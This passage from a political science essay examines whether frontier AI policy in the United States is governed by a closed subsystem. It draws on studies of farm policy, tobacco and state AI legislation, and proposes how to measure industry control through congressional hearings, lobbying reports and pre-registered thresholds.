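Baumgartner and Jones wanted to explain how powerful interests lose, so they chose issues on which those interests had lost, such as pesticides, smoking and nuclear power. These cases can show that certain signs came before a monopoly collapsed, but not how often the same signs appear when a monopoly survives.

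Stores's 2005 dissertation, *African American farmers tilling for congressional attention*, used bills and hearings from 1940 to 1998 to study who controlled farm support. Stores calculated a concentration index for committees in each chamber and examined who testified. Jeff Worsham, who supervised the dissertation, published a similar study in 2006 that used congressional hearings to map the tobacco policy subsystem.

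Stores found that the agriculture committees were at the center of a monopoly that limited which interests were involved. Outside events sometimes disrupted the monopoly and changed policy, but Black farmers gained little. The number of farms they operated fell 98 percent between 1920 and 1997, from 925,710 to 18,451, while the number operated by white farmers fell about 66 percent.

In 1997 more than 1,000 Black farmers sued the Department of Agriculture for discrimination in loans and disaster relief, asking for over $2 billion. The department agreed in 1999 to pay $50,000 to each farmer who could substantiate a claim. Stores concluded that the case had still not brought institutional redress.

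The lawsuit would appear in the table as a new venue, and the settlement as a decision against the department. Both are signs that the monopoly was breaking down, yet the committees remained in charge of farm policy. Compensation for past harm should therefore be treated as weaker evidence of a breakdown than a decision that changes who makes the rules.

### The case that AI policy had no subsystem

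The fourth state is the main alternative to the claim that a closed group governs AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies AI policy in the American states from 2019 to 2022 and argues that AI had no subsystem of its own. AI had no obvious institutional home, no stable coalitions and no fixed party positions.

Advocates could therefore attach AI to whichever existing subsystem gave them the best chance, such as education, employment or criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. Advocates who do it choose a policy area, along with its usual participants, arguments and remedies, whereas venue shopping means choosing an institution.

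The evidence includes four cases:

| Case | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill; a defence lawyers' association opposed it | Passed unanimously as a transparency law |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | No witnesses at the House committee in 2019 | Both parties backed notice and consent in 2019; some Republicans opposed reporting on applicants' race in 2021 |
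| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents against the bill or seeking major changes; 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups in favour | Passed on a party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Six academics in favour of restrictions; two industry witnesses against | Passed with some Republican support |

In Idaho, supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias. Supporters also presented the bill as being about government use of AI, citing a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid programme, and this won over some legislators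 who had opposed it.

The bail insurers had a reason to support regulation, because the software could help courts release people without bail. They would count as business witnesses on a witness list, even though they wanted to restrict AI. In Colorado's facial recognition debate, the developers were almost alone in testifying against the bill. From this evidence, a stable group of AI companies does not appear to control the issue.

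Jacobson and colleagues also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states. Of those who replied, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed over how to regulate, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferring formal government rules.

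The response rate was about 2 percent, and nobody from California or Texas took part. Legislators interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, which could inflate the reported support for early action. The cases are stronger evidence because they include votes and testimony, but all four concern bills that passed. Proposals that an industry quietly stopped would be more informative about a monopoly.

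If no group owns frontier AI as a policy issue, that would explain why many committees hold hearings, few witnesses return and academics are common on early panels. An open contest over the issue would produce the same results. Businesses could also supply many witnesses without controlling policy, since some of them would be asking for protection from AI.

However, the study ends in 2022, and its four cases concern particular uses of AI, so the inclusion rule for frontier AI would exclude them all. A bail insurer has a stake in courtroom software but little reason to care how OpenAI tests its next model. The companies and specialists involved in frontier AI could therefore form a closed group even while state lawmaking on AI in hiring or insurance remained open to many interests.

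Jacobson and colleagues also describe the early flexibility as temporary. They write that lobbying has become more coordinated and that AI is becoming a policy area in its own right. This fits Dye's account of how a subsystem forms, in which committees claim authority, agencies develop specialised capacity, and organised interests gather around shared images of the issue. An analyst can date each step. Once all three have happened, the subsystem is a monopoly if it leaves critics out and an open contest if they participate regularly.

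Almost any mix of committees is compatible with subsystem shopping, so it also needs a prediction that could fail. One possible prediction is that advocates who lose in one policy area will bring back a similar proposal in another. For example, a rule for AI developers might fail as technology policy and return as child safety or national security policy. If such proposals instead keep returning to the same committees, with the same people testifying, frontier AI probably has its own subsystem.

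### What hearings can miss

**A short series**

Congress heard few AI witnesses before 2023, so the useful record covers about four years. That is less than a tenth of the time between the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and the 2009 tobacco law.

To check whether four years of records are enough to tell the four states apart, researchers can cut the records of older issues into four-year pieces, hide the names and dates, and have coders assign each piece to a state. With 20 pieces, five from each state, a coder who guessed would get five right on average and nine or more only about 4 percent of the time. If the coders can't beat guessing on issues whose history is known, four years of AI hearings aren't enough to determine which state AI policy is in.

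Comparing issues at the same age also helps. Dye found that Congress discussed computer networks only sporadically in the early 1980s and that the internet emerged as a distinct policy area in the early 1990s. Hearings from those early years are a fairer comparison for today's AI hearings than hearings on an established industry.

**Party control of witness lists**

Ban and colleagues found that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. A new majority can also change the purpose of hearings. In *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald used transcripts of more than 2,700 House Energy and Commerce hearings from 1969 to 2018 and found that scrutiny of federal agencies had been declining since the late 1980s, then dropped abruptly in 1995, when Republicans took control of the House.

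To separate the effect of party from the effect of subject, an analyst can compare AI hearings with the same committee's hearings on another issue, before and after the majority changes. If the business share of witnesses rises by ten percentage points at the AI hearings and by eight at the others, only the two-point difference could reflect something specific to AI.

**Issues settled without a hearing**

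Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) argue that influencing which economic problems Congress takes up is one of the main ways wealthy interests affect policy. If those interests keep a problem off the agenda, there may be no hearing to count. Even a new law can leave little trace, as the Illinois hiring bill did when it cleared its House committee without debate or witnesses.

The analyst lists every law, regulation, large contract and formal agreement on frontier AI, then records how many had a public hearing beforehand. A steady flow of these decisions with few hearings points to quiet control. If both decisions and hearings are rare, officials may be neglecting the issue.

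The opposite error is to assume that a committee that holds many hearings is scrutinising agencies closely. MacDonald read the chairs' opening statements from 365 hearings that weren't about bills and found that 164 (45 percent) examined no agency decision. In 2015 and 2016, for instance, one subcommittee held nine hearings in a "Disrupter Series" on new technologies without scrutinising any agency. Counts of hearings had suggested that oversight remained strong, but the transcripts showed a long decline. For AI, an analyst should read the opening statements and count separately the hearings that examine a particular decision by a developer or regulator.

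**Influence in private meetings**

The large tobacco settlements of the 1990s came from negotiations between state attorneys general and the companies. According to Derthick, critics complained that the two sides had framed public policy in private to serve their own interests. The tobacco industry faced a powerful opponent in those talks, but most other interested groups had no part in them.

Federal lobbying reports provide a partial check on witness lists. Lobbyists file the reports every quarter, naming their clients, the issues they worked on and the chambers or agencies they contacted. If many of the organisations that lobby most on AI never testify, the witness list is a poor measure of access. The reports don't name the officials whom lobbyists met, so analysts still need official calendars and records requests.

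### What to fix before looking at the results

The analyst should post a dated plan in a public registry before coding begins. It should state:

- the inclusion rule for hearings, the period covered and the closing date;
- whether committees or subcommittees count as venues;
- the baseline issues and the years used for each;
- the witness types, the claims about control and the lowest acceptable kappa;
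- the minimum number of hearings needed for any verdict;
- which policy decisions count, and what each group wanted before officials made them;
- the threshold for each state, and the results that would make the analyst abandon the claim of a monopoly.

A standard for a closed monopoly might require all of the following in two successive Congresses:

- two committees hold at least 60 percent of the hearings;
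- business has at least twice its baseline share of witnesses;
- statements supporting the industry's control outnumber challenges by two to one; and
- the industry gets its way in at least three-quarters of the binding decisions on which it agrees and other groups want something else.

These numbers are only a starting point. The analyst should change the standard before applying it to AI if it does not classify tobacco policy in the 1950s as a monopoly, or if it still classifies pesticide policy as one after the Agriculture Department lost its regulatory role.

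Anyone who has seen the AI figures for 2025 and 2026 can no longer set these thresholds blind. Someone who hasn't seen them could set the thresholds from the older cases. Alternatively, the analyst could treat the existing AI data as practice and apply the plan to the Congress that begins in January 2027. If two states still fit the new data equally well, the analyst should report both and say what observation would distinguish them.
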